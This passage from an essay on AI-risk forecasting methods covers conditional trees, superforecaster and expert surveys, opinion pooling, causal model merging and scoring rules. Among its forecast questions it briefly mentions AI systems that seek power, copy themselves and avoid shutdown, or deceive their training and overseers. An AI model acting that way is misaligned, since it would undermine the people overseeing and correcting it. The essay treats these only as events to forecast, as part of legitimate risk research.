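A separate team turned the suggestions into 75 questions that somebody could settle. For example, one expert worried that an extinction-level virus might be physically possible and within reach of small groups. In the final wording, at least 60% of a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists must agree by 2030 that someone could create such a pathogen within 70 years, and at least 30% must agree that it could cost less than $5 million.

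Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The main survey then used 13 questions, 11 from the interviews and two from forecasting platforms, and the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts answered three or six questions each, so each question got only four to six expert answers. In a later survey, the superforecasters answered two more questions from the interviews and eight more from the platforms. The superforecasters initially put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at 16.8%.

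| Event, in brief | Superforecasters: change in risk | Superforecasters: uncertainty removed | Experts: change in risk | Experts: uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050, and the response does little good | × 23 | 6.3% | not asked | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel or housing | × 13 | 3.6% | × 1.9 | 1.3% |
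| By 2050, developers have to shut down a costly AI system that sought power | × 2.4 | 1.6% | × 1.4 | 3.0% |
| By 2030, experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | × 1.9 | 1.4% | × 0.8 | 0.2% |
| By 2070, investment is high, alignment looks very hard, and politicians pay little attention | × 1.3 | 0.5% | × 4.2 | 10.2% |
| By 2070, there is no aligned AGI | × 0.8 | 0.4% | × 1.5 | 14.7% |

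Interview questions about 2030 were nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular platform questions about the same period (p = .025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but chance could explain the difference (p = .10). Both ratios compare small numbers. The average interview question about 2030 reduced a superforecaster's uncertainty by 1.2%, and the average platform question by just over 0.1%.

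The comparison is also biased towards the interviews. These same superforecasters had already screened most of the interview questions for informativeness, whereas the platform questions were chosen for their popularity. As a check, McCaslin and colleagues included two interview questions drawn at random from those that did badly in the screen. These removed 0.02% and 0.26% of the uncertainty, about the same on average as the platform questions. So the ninefold advantage comes from interviewing and screening together. The screen was unreliable, though, since the question about a million deaths failed it but ended up scoring highest.

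A single answer could dominate an average. One superforecaster gave the event in which AI shuts people out of ordinary life a 0.5% chance, but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. For that person, learning whether the event happened would remove 25% of the uncertainty about extinction. The average in the table is 3.6%, but without that person it is about 0.5%. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no significant difference between any two questions within a group and period.

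The paper acknowledges other limits. There is little evidence that anyone can forecast accurately over decades, or that people are good at conditional forecasts at all. Many of the superforecasters at first gave answers that failed the coherence test. The experts were all worried and the superforecasters were all sceptical, so the differences between the two columns could come from training, forecasting skill or views about AI.

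In the last row of the table, "There is no aligned AGI" raised the experts' estimate of the risk but lowered the superforecasters'. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took it as a sign that nobody had built AGI of any kind. A question about a good outcome would have the same ambiguity, so it should say "Suppose that someone has built AGI" before it mentions alignment.

### Signs of danger and causes of safety

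McCaslin and colleagues note that they neither restricted interviewees to causes nor asked whether the links in their trees were causal, so an event could be included purely as a symptom. Every number in the table therefore applies to learning that an event has happened, and may not apply to bringing it about.

Defining the event precisely matters most for alarming incidents. After the Forecasting Research Institute published a summary of the study, a commenter asked why the experts thought extinction was so much more likely after a "warning shot", the event in which AI systems shut people out of voting or housing. The commenter's point was that such an event might show that AI is dangerous, but might also frighten governments into acting. One of the researchers replied that very few experts had answered, and that this kind of incident might not provoke a useful reaction. Another project,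 with many of the same people, asked about incidents that killed large numbers of people or did great damage. The worried participants said that such incidents would *lower* their estimate of the risk, mostly for the commenter's reasons. An incident can raise or lower the estimate depending on its kind, so "an AI disaster occurs" would be a bad event to put in a tree.

The interviews also mostly traced rising risk. By default, interviewers asked for a path of increasingly strong danger signals, and they asked for reassuring events only occasionally, for instance when someone started with a very high estimate. Changing the final question from "extinction" to "no extinction" does not change any value of information, because the formula treats an outcome and its opposite alike. But people who spend an hour looking for bad news will think of different events from people looking for good news.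 Someone interested in a good outcome would do better to ask for events that would raise its probability, which should produce a list with more working safeguards and fewer disasters.

### Sixteen combinations

Rating events one at a time doesn't show how they combine. McCaslin and colleagues therefore asked the superforecasters for a complete table covering the first four events listed above. Seven responded. For each of the 16 combinations of the four events happening or not, they gave the probability of that combination and the probability of extinction given that combination, or 32 numbers per person. The 16 combination probabilities had to sum to 100%, and the form showed respondents the overall risk their answers implied. The researchers didn't give the task to the experts because they thought it was too laborious.

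| Situation | Risk of extinction | Compared with the overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four events happens | about 0.3% | × 0.3 |
| Neither the deaths nor the pathogens | about 0.5% | about half |
| Overall | 0.94% | × 1 |
| Both the deaths and the pathogens | 6.2% | × 6.6 |
| All four events happen | about 10% | × 10.7 |

The table shows that multiplying separate ratings can overstate the combined effect of several events. In the superforecasters' earlier ratings of single events, the four events multiplied the risk of extinction by about 23, 13, 2.4 and 1.9. Multiplying these figures together gives about 1,400, which would raise a starting risk of 0.25% to an impossible 350%. When the superforecasters were asked directly about all four events together, their combined answer was that extinction would be 10.7 times as likely.

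The 10.7 for the combinations and the 23 for mass deaths alone are different kinds of average, so the lower figure is not evidence that the events largely substitute for one another. For single events, the researchers averaged each person's multiplier, which meant that a person who went from 0.1% to 10% counted as 100 and dominated the average. For the combinations, they averaged the probabilities before dividing, which gives the most weight to whoever thinks the risk is highest. The combined tree therefore depends heavily on one of the seven people, who put the risk at 4.2% and so contributed 0.6 percentage points to the average.

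We also can't detect an interaction from the best and worst rows alone. The risk is about 36 times as high with all four events as with none, but the gap would be almost as large if each event multiplied the risk by 2.4 regardless of the others. To detect an interaction, we need the 14 rows in between, which let us compare the effect of one event when another has happened and when it hasn't. The researchers published all 16 rows, so we can make that comparison, but it would describe only the seven respondents, not superforecasters in general.

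In the survey, the superforecasters gave the deaths and the pathogens together a 2.8% chance, but that combination accounts for about 19% of their total risk (0.0282 × 6.21 / 0.94). The two events may also be more likely to occur together than they would be by chance, because the superforecasters' separate estimates of 6% and 39% would give 2.3% for the pair if the events were independent. But the gap is small, and the three figures come from three different surveys.

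Completing the table may also have changed people's minds. Two of the seven had raised their estimates of overall risk about fourfold since the main survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five had not changed theirs. McCaslin and colleagues mention events in the intervening months and thinking through the scenarios as possible reasons. The unpacking effect would also raise estimates, since the form listed four ways things could get worse and none they could get better. A table about a good outcome should include both factors that make it more likely and factors that make it less likely.

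### Two camps that hardly moved

The eight superforecasters had already spent weeks arguing with people who disagreed with them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, with a journal version in 2025) describes this *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023, 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, met 11 experts who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. They read, wrote, talked by video, and looked for questions whose answers, mostly known by 2030, would change each side's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

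The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received from policymakers and the public since the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the continued disagreement, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

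Rosenberg and colleagues also measured the *value of discrimination*, which is how much the answer to a question should narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer would narrow the median pair's gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

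Even a 5% score for value of information requires a considerable change in the forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried participant who starts with a risk estimate of 25% and considers an event with a 20% chance. If the event would lower the estimate to 6% and its absence would raise it to 30%, the question removes about 5% of the uncertainty. At least half the participants in each group found a question that was this informative to them or more so. The slowdown in the running example scores 16% only because the example is simplified so that three factors account for everything.

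The two sides' disagreements closely resemble a list of explanations for a good outcome. They differed over how long AI would take to far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would stay difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. They agreed that AI able to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking would probably exist by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group). But the median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 in the worried group. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% and 40% for a set of very bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. A sceptic may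 therefore attribute a good outcome this century to slow progress, while a worried participant would credit alignment work. The date in the definition of the outcome can determine which explanations look important.

The groups also trusted different kinds of argument. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and doubted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group reasoned from what tends to happen to a species when a more intelligent one arrives. Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour were more likely than theory to change the sceptics' minds.

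The project rated its questions one at a time. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in its summary that the events are presumably correlated, but it doesn't know by how much, so it can't tell how people would react in 2030 to several of them at once. The following year's survey of 16 combinations addressed that problem for four events and seven people.

### Getting by with fewer answers

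With *n* factors there are 2 to the power *n* combinations. To fill in a complete table, a forecaster has to give the probability of each combination except the last, which follows from the rest, and the chance of a good outcome under each one. That is 15 answers for three factors, 31 for four and 2,047 for ten. Anyone who asks about more than four or so factors has to replace some of these answers with assumptions.

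One assumption is *independence given a shared cause*. The running example uses it by linking alignment and oversight only through the pace of development. The forecaster gives the chance of a slowdown, then the chance that each safeguard works with and without one. For five safeguards this takes 11 answers, instead of the 63 needed without the assumption. The assumption fails if something besides the shared cause links the safeguards. For example, AI systems that are good at deception might defeat both training and overseers. Without the assumption, the forecaster's five answers about the two safeguards would be consistent with any chance of a good outcome from 46% to 70%. To test the assumption, the asker can say, "Suppose development slowed. If you then learned that alignment had failed, would you change your forecast for oversight?" If the forecaster says yes, the tree needs another branch.

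*Noisy-OR* reduces the number of questions about the outcome instead. The forecaster says how likely each safeguard, if it works, is to secure a good outcome by itself, and adds a "leak", which is the chance of a good outcome when no safeguard works. If the separate chances are independent, then

P(bad outcome) = (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …,

with one term for each safeguard that works. Suppose a working alignment method secures a good outcome with probability 0.9 and working oversight with probability 0.8, and the leak is 0.1. The chance of a good outcome is then 91% with alignment alone, 82% with oversight alone, 98% with both and 10% with neither. Using the example's probabilities for those four cases, the overall chance is 60%. For ten safeguards, noisy-OR takes 11 answers where the full table takes 1,024.

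The formula suits safeguards that can replace one another. It gives badly wrong answers for safeguards that need each other, because it would still give 91% for alignment alone. It also can't represent a safeguard that undermines another, as in the story of the city whose rescue removed the pressure for a ban. The asker can check the formula with one extra question about the two safeguards together. If the forecaster says 85% where the formula gives 98%, the asker shouldn't use the formula.

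An asker can also collect the probability of each factor and of each pair of factors holding together, which takes 55 answers for ten factors, and assume that the strength of the link between any two factors (measured as an odds ratio) doesn't depend on a third. In the three-factor example, pairs alone left a range of 62% to 70% for the chance that at least one factor holds. Adding this assumption gives the true figure and recovers the whole probability column of the combination table, because alignment and oversight are unconnected whether or not development slows. The assumption would fail for a forecaster who thinks alignment and oversight are linked only during a race.

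A *Bayesian network* is a diagram that combines such shortcuts. Arrows run to each factor from the factors that bear on it directly, and the forecaster estimates its probability only for each combination of those factors' states. For example, arrows would run from slower development to alignment and oversight, and from those two to the outcome. McCaslin and colleagues describe their trees as simplified Bayesian networks that subject experts can learn without a background in statistics.

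### Larger models of AI risk

Since 2025, researchers have begun building bigger models of particular dangers from AI, often with regulators in mind. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the approach of SaferAI, an AI risk management organization. They developed it for cyberattacks, where the risk depends on how many groups attack, how often each tries, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. They first estimate these quantities without AI assistance, then ask how AI changes them.

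The experts make conditional forecasts with about five branches instead of two. Each branch assumes that a particular task from a standard test is the hardest one an AI system can do reliably. The experts then estimate how likely a criminal group with access to that system is to succeed at a given step. They may infer what else such a system could do, so the test result is evidence of the system's ability, not a cause of harm. They answer alone, discuss their answers, and answer again, each time giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. A computer then draws thousands of values from the ranges and calculates the spread of total damage.

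Because few people know both AI and the relevant kind of crime, Murray and colleagues also run a simulated panel of language models, after comparing the models' estimates with those of human experts. This makes large networks practical, since fatigue doesn't limit how many questions a model can answer. But models with similar training may share the same mistakes, so agreement within a simulated panel is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people.

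They report a trade-off in how finely to divide a problem. Small steps are easier to estimate, match the available tests better, and show where a defence would do most good. But a list of steps will omit some routes that an expert judging the whole problem would have allowed for. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for the same step, in which case the combined figure doesn't describe a coherent scenario. Their rule is to stop dividing when the choice of parts would add more error than it removes, typically because there are data on how often the whole succeeds but not on how it succeeds. Nobody has such data for advanced AI, so the asker has to judge how much a forecaster can sensibly consider at once.

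They also avoid steps whose result would change which steps come next in an attack. This keeps the arithmetic manageable for a crime like burglary, where events happen in a fixed order. A model of a good outcome would have to include such steps, because whether development slows changes the odds at every later step.

There is little evidence that these models are right. Murray and colleagues tested whether reviewers were paying attention by giving a cybersecurity expert 12 estimates, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved one person in a field with many past cases. Murray and colleagues say there is too little data on harm from AI to test the totals, and they don't claim that the method works for diffuse harms that build up over time. Loss of control over AI poses another difficulty because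 there is no world without AI to use as a baseline.

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts to compare this approach with one based on Bayesian networks. They say networks make the assumed causes explicit and let people update an estimate as test results and incidents come in. But the number of probabilities needed grows quickly with the size of the network, the calculations become heavy, and experts struggle to supply well-calibrated figures. Older methods from nuclear power and aerospace assume that engineers can list the ways a system may fail, which they can't do for general-purpose AI. The European Union's code of practice for such AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is.

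## Combining answers from many forecasters

Even if every forecaster on a panel gives coherent answers, a summary of those answers can be incoherent or describe a view that nobody on the panel holds.

### Medians and hidden camps

Suppose three forecasters take the good outcome as given and divide 100% among three explanations.

| | Alignment only | Oversight only | Both worked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
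| First forecaster | 70% | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| Second forecaster | 20% | 70% | 10% | 100% |
| Third forecaster | 10% | 20% | 70% | 100% |
| *Median* | 20% | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| *Mean* | 33% | 37% | 30% | 100% |

The medians add up to only 50%, and in other cases they can add up to more than 100%. If the three forecasters had answered 45/45/10, 45/10/45 and 10/45/45, every median would be 45% and the total would be 135%. Rescaling the medians to total 100% doesn't fix the problem, because in the first case it would give "both worked" 20%, while the forecasters' average is 30%.

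Other summaries can also produce probabilities that don't sum to 100%. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reports a theorem from the early 1980s about rules that combine several people's probabilities into one coherent set. If a rule sets each event's probability using only the answers about that event, and returns the common answer when everyone agrees, then with more than two possibilities it must be a weighted average with the same weights for every event. Medians meet both conditions but aren't weighted averages, so they aren't always coherent. The theorem also rules out giving alignment researchers more weight on alignment and diplomats more weight on slowdowns, as many askers would like to do, because the pooled probabilities might then not sum to 100%.

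Averages sum to 100%, but they can hide disagreement, as the medians did in the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues. Suppose half of a panel answers 80/10/10 and the other half answers 10/80/10. The averages are 45%, 45% and 10%, the same as if every member had answered 45/45/10. The medians are also 45%, 45% and 10%, because each falls midway between the two groups' answers. Yet a study that showed which safeguard matters more would change many minds on the divided panel.

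### Averages that create a link

Suppose two respondents disagree about whether development will slow. The first is certain that it will, and so gives alignment a 0.7 chance of working and oversight a 0.6 chance. The second is certain that it won't, and gives them 0.3 and 0.2. Both think that the two safeguards are independent and that either is enough for a good outcome. The questionnaire covers only the safeguards.

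| | First respondent | Second respondent | Average of the tables | Average of each factor, then multiply | Geometric pool of the tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Alignment only | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Oversight only | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Neither works | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| *Good outcome* | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

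In the averaged table, oversight works 48% of the time if alignment works (0.24 / 0.5) and 32% of the time if it fails, even though each respondent treats the two as independent. Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014) show in *Aggregating Causal Judgments* that averaging two such experts equally keeps the factors independent only if the experts agree on the probability of at least one of them. Here the respondents differ by 0.4 on each factor, so the averaged probability that both work is 0.04 higher than it would be under independence, which is a quarter of 0.4 × 0.4.

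The link is correct for a reader who doesn't know which respondent to trust, because news that alignment had worked would be evidence that the first respondent was right about the slowdown. But it is wrong as a description of what the panel believes. The forecaster in the running example gives a slowdown a 40% chance, so weighting the first respondent at 40% and the second at 60% reproduces that forecaster's probabilities for the two safeguards. The respondents disagreed about whether there would be a slowdown, and the questionnaire should have asked about it.

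Averaging the forecasts for each factor and then multiplying the averages preserves independence, but the result, a 70% chance of a good outcome, no longer matches the 66% average of the respondents' own forecasts of the outcome. If respondents see a link between factors, the asker could average their answers to each conditional question, but the result then depends on the order of the questions. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) gives an example with two agents and two events. The chance that both events happen is 30% when the sequence starts with one event and 33% when it starts with the other. Averaging the agents' whole probability tables gives 36%.

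The *geometric pool* multiplies the respondents' probabilities for each combination, takes the square root of each product (for two people), and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the table contains only two factors and everyone agrees they are independent, they stay independent in the pooled table. But the result depends on how finely the table divides the possibilities. Pooling the tables gives a 69.0% probability of a good outcome, while pooling the two forecasts of a good outcome directly gives 70.6%.

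Pooling can also create spurious links between factors when the table includes the outcome and respondents disagree about what produces it. Suppose the second respondent thought a good outcome needed *both* safeguards. If only one safeguard worked, each respondent would consider the outcome the other expected impossible. The pool would therefore assign zero probability to every future in which only one works, which would imply that alignment and oversight always succeed or fail together.

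| Rule | Chance of a good outcome equals the pool of respondents' own forecasts | Same answer whether we pool before or after supposing a good outcome | Keeps independence that everyone accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the tables | yes | no | no |
| Geometric pool of the tables | no | yes | for two factors alone, but not in general |
| Average each factor, then multiply | no | no | yes, but also imposes it on people who see a link |

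No other rule would fill the whole table with "yes". Pennock and Wellman cite a 1987 proof by Christian Genest and Carl Wagner about rules in which the pooled odds between two combinations depend only on what respondents said about those two. With five or more combinations, no such rule keeps every independence that respondents share, unless it simply copies one respondent. Pennock and Wellman prove that requiring the rule to keep only independence between the listed factors doesn't help if it must also respect unanimous answers. Dietrich and List question whether a rule should have to keep every shared independence. They think it should keep an independence that reflects how causes are connected, but needn't keep one that is a numerical coincidence.

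The middle column matters for any question that takes the good outcome as given. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) credits Norman Dalkey with observing that averaging first and then conditioning usually gives a different result from conditioning first and then averaging. In the example, alignment is the only safeguard that worked in 32% of the first respondent's good outcomes and 55% of the second's, which average 43%. The averaged table gives 0.26 / 0.66, or 39%. Its figure is lower because it weights the respondents by their probabilities of a good outcome (0.88 and 0.44), so the first counts twice as much. Averaging the answers gives equal weight to pessimists, who don't expect a good outcome. That suits a survey of opinion, but the averaged table is better for someone who wants to know which respondent's picture to believe if things go well.

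### Small probabilities and extreme answers

For a yes/no question, the geometric pool is the geometric mean of the odds. The forum discussion *aggregating forecasts* gives the example of forecasts of 80% and 99% for rain. These are odds of 4 to 1 and 99 to 1, and their geometric mean is about 19.9 to 1, which gives a pooled forecast of 95.2%. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 89.5%. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities instead of the odds would be a mistake, because it would give 89% for rain and 4.5% for no rain, which don't sum to 100%.

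The two means are close when everyone answers between about 20% and 80%, and far apart when some answers are tiny. Here are four panels' forecasts of a catastrophe.

| Answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.01% and 66% | 33% | 1.4% |
| Nine at 0.1%, one at 50% | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Nine at 10%, one at one in a billion | 9.0% | 1.7% |

In the third row, one person's answer accounts for 98% of the arithmetic mean. A single high answer had a similar effect on the average risk in the Forecasting Research Institute's tree study. The geometric mean is sensitive to very low answers instead, as the last row shows, and one answer of exactly 0% would make it zero whatever the other nine people said. Anyone who uses it has to decide in advance how to handle zeros, and a small change in the replacement value, say from 0.1% to 0.0001%, can noticeably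 change the result.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, argues for the arithmetic mean using the example in the first row. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can't tell which of two experts to trust. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the chance of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of their estimates. By the same reasoning, someone torn between Cappelen and colleagues' strong optimist and pessimist, in the second row, should answer 33%. The geometric mean makes more sense when all the forecasters are judging the same evidence with some error. It has tended to score better than the arithmetic mean on forecasting sites, but the questions there resolve quickly and seldom concern events this rare or this disputed.

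Dietrich and List think averaging probabilities is fair to the members of a group but doesn't make the best use of their evidence. They favour the geometric pool if members have the same information, and multiplying if each has some private information. For example, if two people started at even odds and separate evidence moved each to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, their combined odds would be 16 to 1, or 94%. Most forecasters of AI risk have read the same arguments, so multiplying would probably make a panel far too confident.

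### When experts disagree about the causes

So far, the respondents have disagreed about numbers. They may also disagree about which factors affect which, and averaging their answers won't resolve that. Alrajeh and colleagues propose a way to combine the judgments of such experts, each of whom supplies a causal model made of structural equations.

Two models are *compatible* if, for every factor they share, one model's account of what determines that factor contains the other's. The fuller account may add intermediate steps, but it has to trace the factor back to the same shared causes, with no outside influence that bypasses them. The models must also agree on the factor's value whenever someone sets the other shared factors to the same values. Suppose one expert thinks that slower development makes alignment succeed, and another that it does so by giving researchers more time. Their models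 are compatible if their equations agree. If a third expert thinks pace has no effect on alignment, that expert's model is incompatible with both. To merge compatible models, we take each factor's equation from whichever model has the fuller account of it. Everything either model implies about its own factors stays true in the merged model.

To assign weights, a policymaker first states how confident they are that each expert is right. The method assumes that whether one expert is right is independent of whether the others are. For each set of experts, it calculates the probability that they are right and all the others are wrong. It then discards sets whose models are incompatible and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

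The worked example is about famine. All three experts agree that rainfall affects crop yields. Expert 1 thinks that political conflict causes famine only by reducing yields, while expert 2 thinks that it causes famine directly. Expert 3 agrees with expert 2 and adds that government corruption causes the conflict. The policymaker's confidence is 0.4 in expert 1, 0.6 in expert 2 and 0.5 in expert 3. Only experts 2 and 3 are compatible with each other.

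| Who is right | Calculation | Weight after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 only | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 14% |
| Expert 2 only | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 32% |
| Expert 3 only | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 21% |
| Experts 2 and 3 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 32% |

The weights sum to 99% because of rounding. The chance that an action works is the total weight of the models in which it works. Reducing corruption could prevent famine only in expert 3's model, which has a weight of 54%.

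I doubt the independence assumption here. Expert 3's model contains everything in expert 2's, so expert 3 can hardly be right while expert 2 is wrong. Removing the row for that case lowers the 54% to 41%. A related problem would arise with AI forecasters from the same circles, because the method would treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

Two models can conflict in some parts and still be compatible in others. Alrajeh and colleagues compare accounts of how prisoners became radicalized in Pennsylvania and in Texas. The accounts give different causes for disorder in the prisons, but the parts about prisoners' ties to outside communities are compatible. Merging those parts identifies actions that should help in both places. Similarly, two AI experts who disagree about alignment might still agree on what makes oversight work.

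A majority vote on each causal link can turn coherent diagrams into an incoherent one, even though the method looks simpler. Bradley and colleagues show this with an example about famine, and the same pattern could arise with AI. Suppose one expert thinks that oversight causes public alarm, which causes a slowdown. Another thinks that alarm causes a slowdown, which improves oversight. A third thinks that a slowdown improves oversight, which causes alarm. Each link gets two votes out of three, so the majority's diagram is a loop in which every factor is among its own causes. Averaging coherent probability tables avoids this problem because the result is always coherent.

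They prove that the problem is general. With three or more factors, no rule can do all four of these things: accept any set of circle-free diagrams, always return a circle-free one, decide each link only from the opinions about that link without favouring yes or no, and avoid copying a single expert. The easiest solution is for the experts to agree on the order of the factors in time, with causes before effects. Otherwise the asker can require a larger majority for each link, more than two-thirds with three factors and more than 90% with ten, though this may leave very few links. Alrajeh and colleagues avoid the problem by never merging incompatible models.

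Once there is an agreed diagram, Bradley and colleagues pool the probabilities in a second step, one conditional question at a time. Averaging then can't restore links missing from the diagram, and the asker can give the diplomats more weight on questions about slowdowns. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, similarly pool probabilities for "basic" events first, then use the results to constrain the other probabilities. However, a respondent who rejects a link in the agreed diagram still has to answer a question that assumes it. They may estimate how likely the effect is if they learn that the cause occurred, if someone makes it occur, or if the diagram is true.

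### What to publish

Publishing each respondent's complete table, without names, is most useful. Readers can then apply any pooling rule and check whether an apparent link between factors comes from the forecasters' own answers or from averaging them. On a small panel, someone's answers may reveal who they are, so the asker should get permission beforehand. When respondents considered different factors, the entries they left blank should not be filled in. Pettigrew (2022) notes that there are few proposals for pooling the judgments of people who considered different sets of claims, and criticizes the existing ones before offering another.

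The quartiles and full range for each answer show more than the median alone, and a chart of individual answers would have revealed the two camps immediately. It also helps to group forecasters by an answer that might explain their others, such as the probability they give to a slowdown, and to report the size of each group. The asker should choose which answer to group by before looking at the results, because any panel will split into camps if someone tries enough ways of dividing it.

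Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that a group's opinion need not be a single set of probabilities. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, survey methods that use a range instead, so the two respondents above would jointly put the probability of a good outcome at 44% to 88%. A range shows how much respondents disagree, but one extreme estimate can make it so wide that it is almost uninformative.

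If readers need a single figure, I would average the whole tables, because the result sums to 100% and matches the average forecast of a good outcome. For rare outcomes, I would also report the geometric mean of odds. The asker should choose the averaging method before seeing any answers, and state whether they pooled the tables first or calculated each person's result first. In the two-respondent example, that choice changes alignment's but-for share from 39% to 43%.

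## Settling and scoring answers about causes

An asker who wants to give accurate forecasters more weight has to settle the question before scoring their answers. Most people will be able to see whether the outcome was good, but nobody will be able to see whether slower development caused it, because we can't observe the same world with faster development. If the outcome is bad, there may be nobody left to check the answers or pay for good ones.

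A single settled answer is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Advanced AI will arrive only once, and according to Telling the Future's *The forecasting proficiency test*, it takes around 100 questions to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones.

### Scoring overlapping answers

Under a *proper scoring rule*, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. The Brier score, for example, is a penalty equal to the squared gap between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The forecaster in the running example thinks there is a 75% chance that alignment worked, given a good outcome. The penalty for answering 75% is 0.0625 if alignment worked and 0.5625 if it did not, so the expected penalty is 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625, or about 0.19. Answering 50% or 100% would raise it to 0.25. Without the squaring, the forecaster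 could lower the expected penalty by exaggerating, because it would be 0.375 for answering 75% and 0.25 for answering 100%.

The rule still works if the asker cancels the question after a bad outcome. Cancelling reduces the expected penalty for every answer by the same proportion, so 75% remains the best answer.

Problems start when several factors hold but the asker counts only one as the reason. Suppose two safeguards, alignment and oversight, both work. Maya was sure that both would work. Tom was sure that alignment would work and oversight would fail. Lena was sure that exactly one would work but had no idea which, so on a list with two options she and Maya both answer 50/50. Here are their Brier penalties, added up over the options or questions.

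| How the asker records the result | Maya | Tom | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive list, alignment named as the reason | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Exclusive list, credit split equally | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Separate yes/no questions | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Exclusive list with a "both worked" option | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

If the asker names alignment as the cause, Maya, who was right about everything, scores worse than Tom, who was wrong about oversight. Splitting the credit corrects that but still gives Lena a perfect score for a false belief. Only separate questions or a "both worked" option put Maya ahead of the other two.

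Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, prefers the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the recorded answer, but adds that the two scores often differ little in practice. They can differ greatly when a judge must choose among true answers. A forecaster who foresaw that both safeguards would work, but gave zero probability to the one the judge named, would receive an infinite logarithmic penalty.

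### Who decides what the reason was

The quickest way to settle a causal question is to let its author decide. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* leaves mixed cases to its author, who will look for the "most salient proximal cause of our survival" and, if several causes apply, choose the one that "seems most decisive in preventing extinction". These tests can conflict. In the running example, slower development is never the proximal cause, because it works only through the safeguards. But in about a tenth of good outcomes both safeguards would have failed without it, so it could be judged the most decisive. Traders have to guess which test the author will favour.

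Overlapping options also make answers hard to score. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a study whose prompt asked for exactly one "primary cause" of an AI catastrophe. One option, organizational risks, included the theft of an AI system by malicious actors. Another, malicious use, covered what the thieves might do with it. A judge would have to decide which option such a theft belonged to before scoring an answer about it.

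A but-for clause gives the judge a clearer test. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 forecasters, counted extinction as due to AI only if it would not have happened but for AI's involvement within the preceding year. Ezra Karger, one of the organizers, describes the questions more loosely in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, saying they were about whether each danger would be "responsible for" extinction. The difference matters if a nuclear war and an AI-designed pathogen strike together and either alone would have killed everyone. Many people would hold both responsible, but neither passes a but-for test.

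The one-year limit stops a judge from tracing blame back to the invention of the computer, but it would also exclude an AI system that ruined the world's farmland two years before the last people starved. A question about a good outcome needs a much longer limit, because a slowdown helps by giving researchers years to work.

Other question writers leave the decision to a panel. One question in the conditional-tree study by McCaslin and colleagues covers companies that cause at least $10 billion of damage or 1,000 deaths. For the harm to count, experts must conclude that it "would not have occurred in the absence of AI systems used by the company". The wording doesn't specify what the company would have used instead, so one expert might imagine human staff and another might imagine simpler software. Another question uses history textbooks or a survey of experts to settle, by 2060, whether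 an "AI race" took place.

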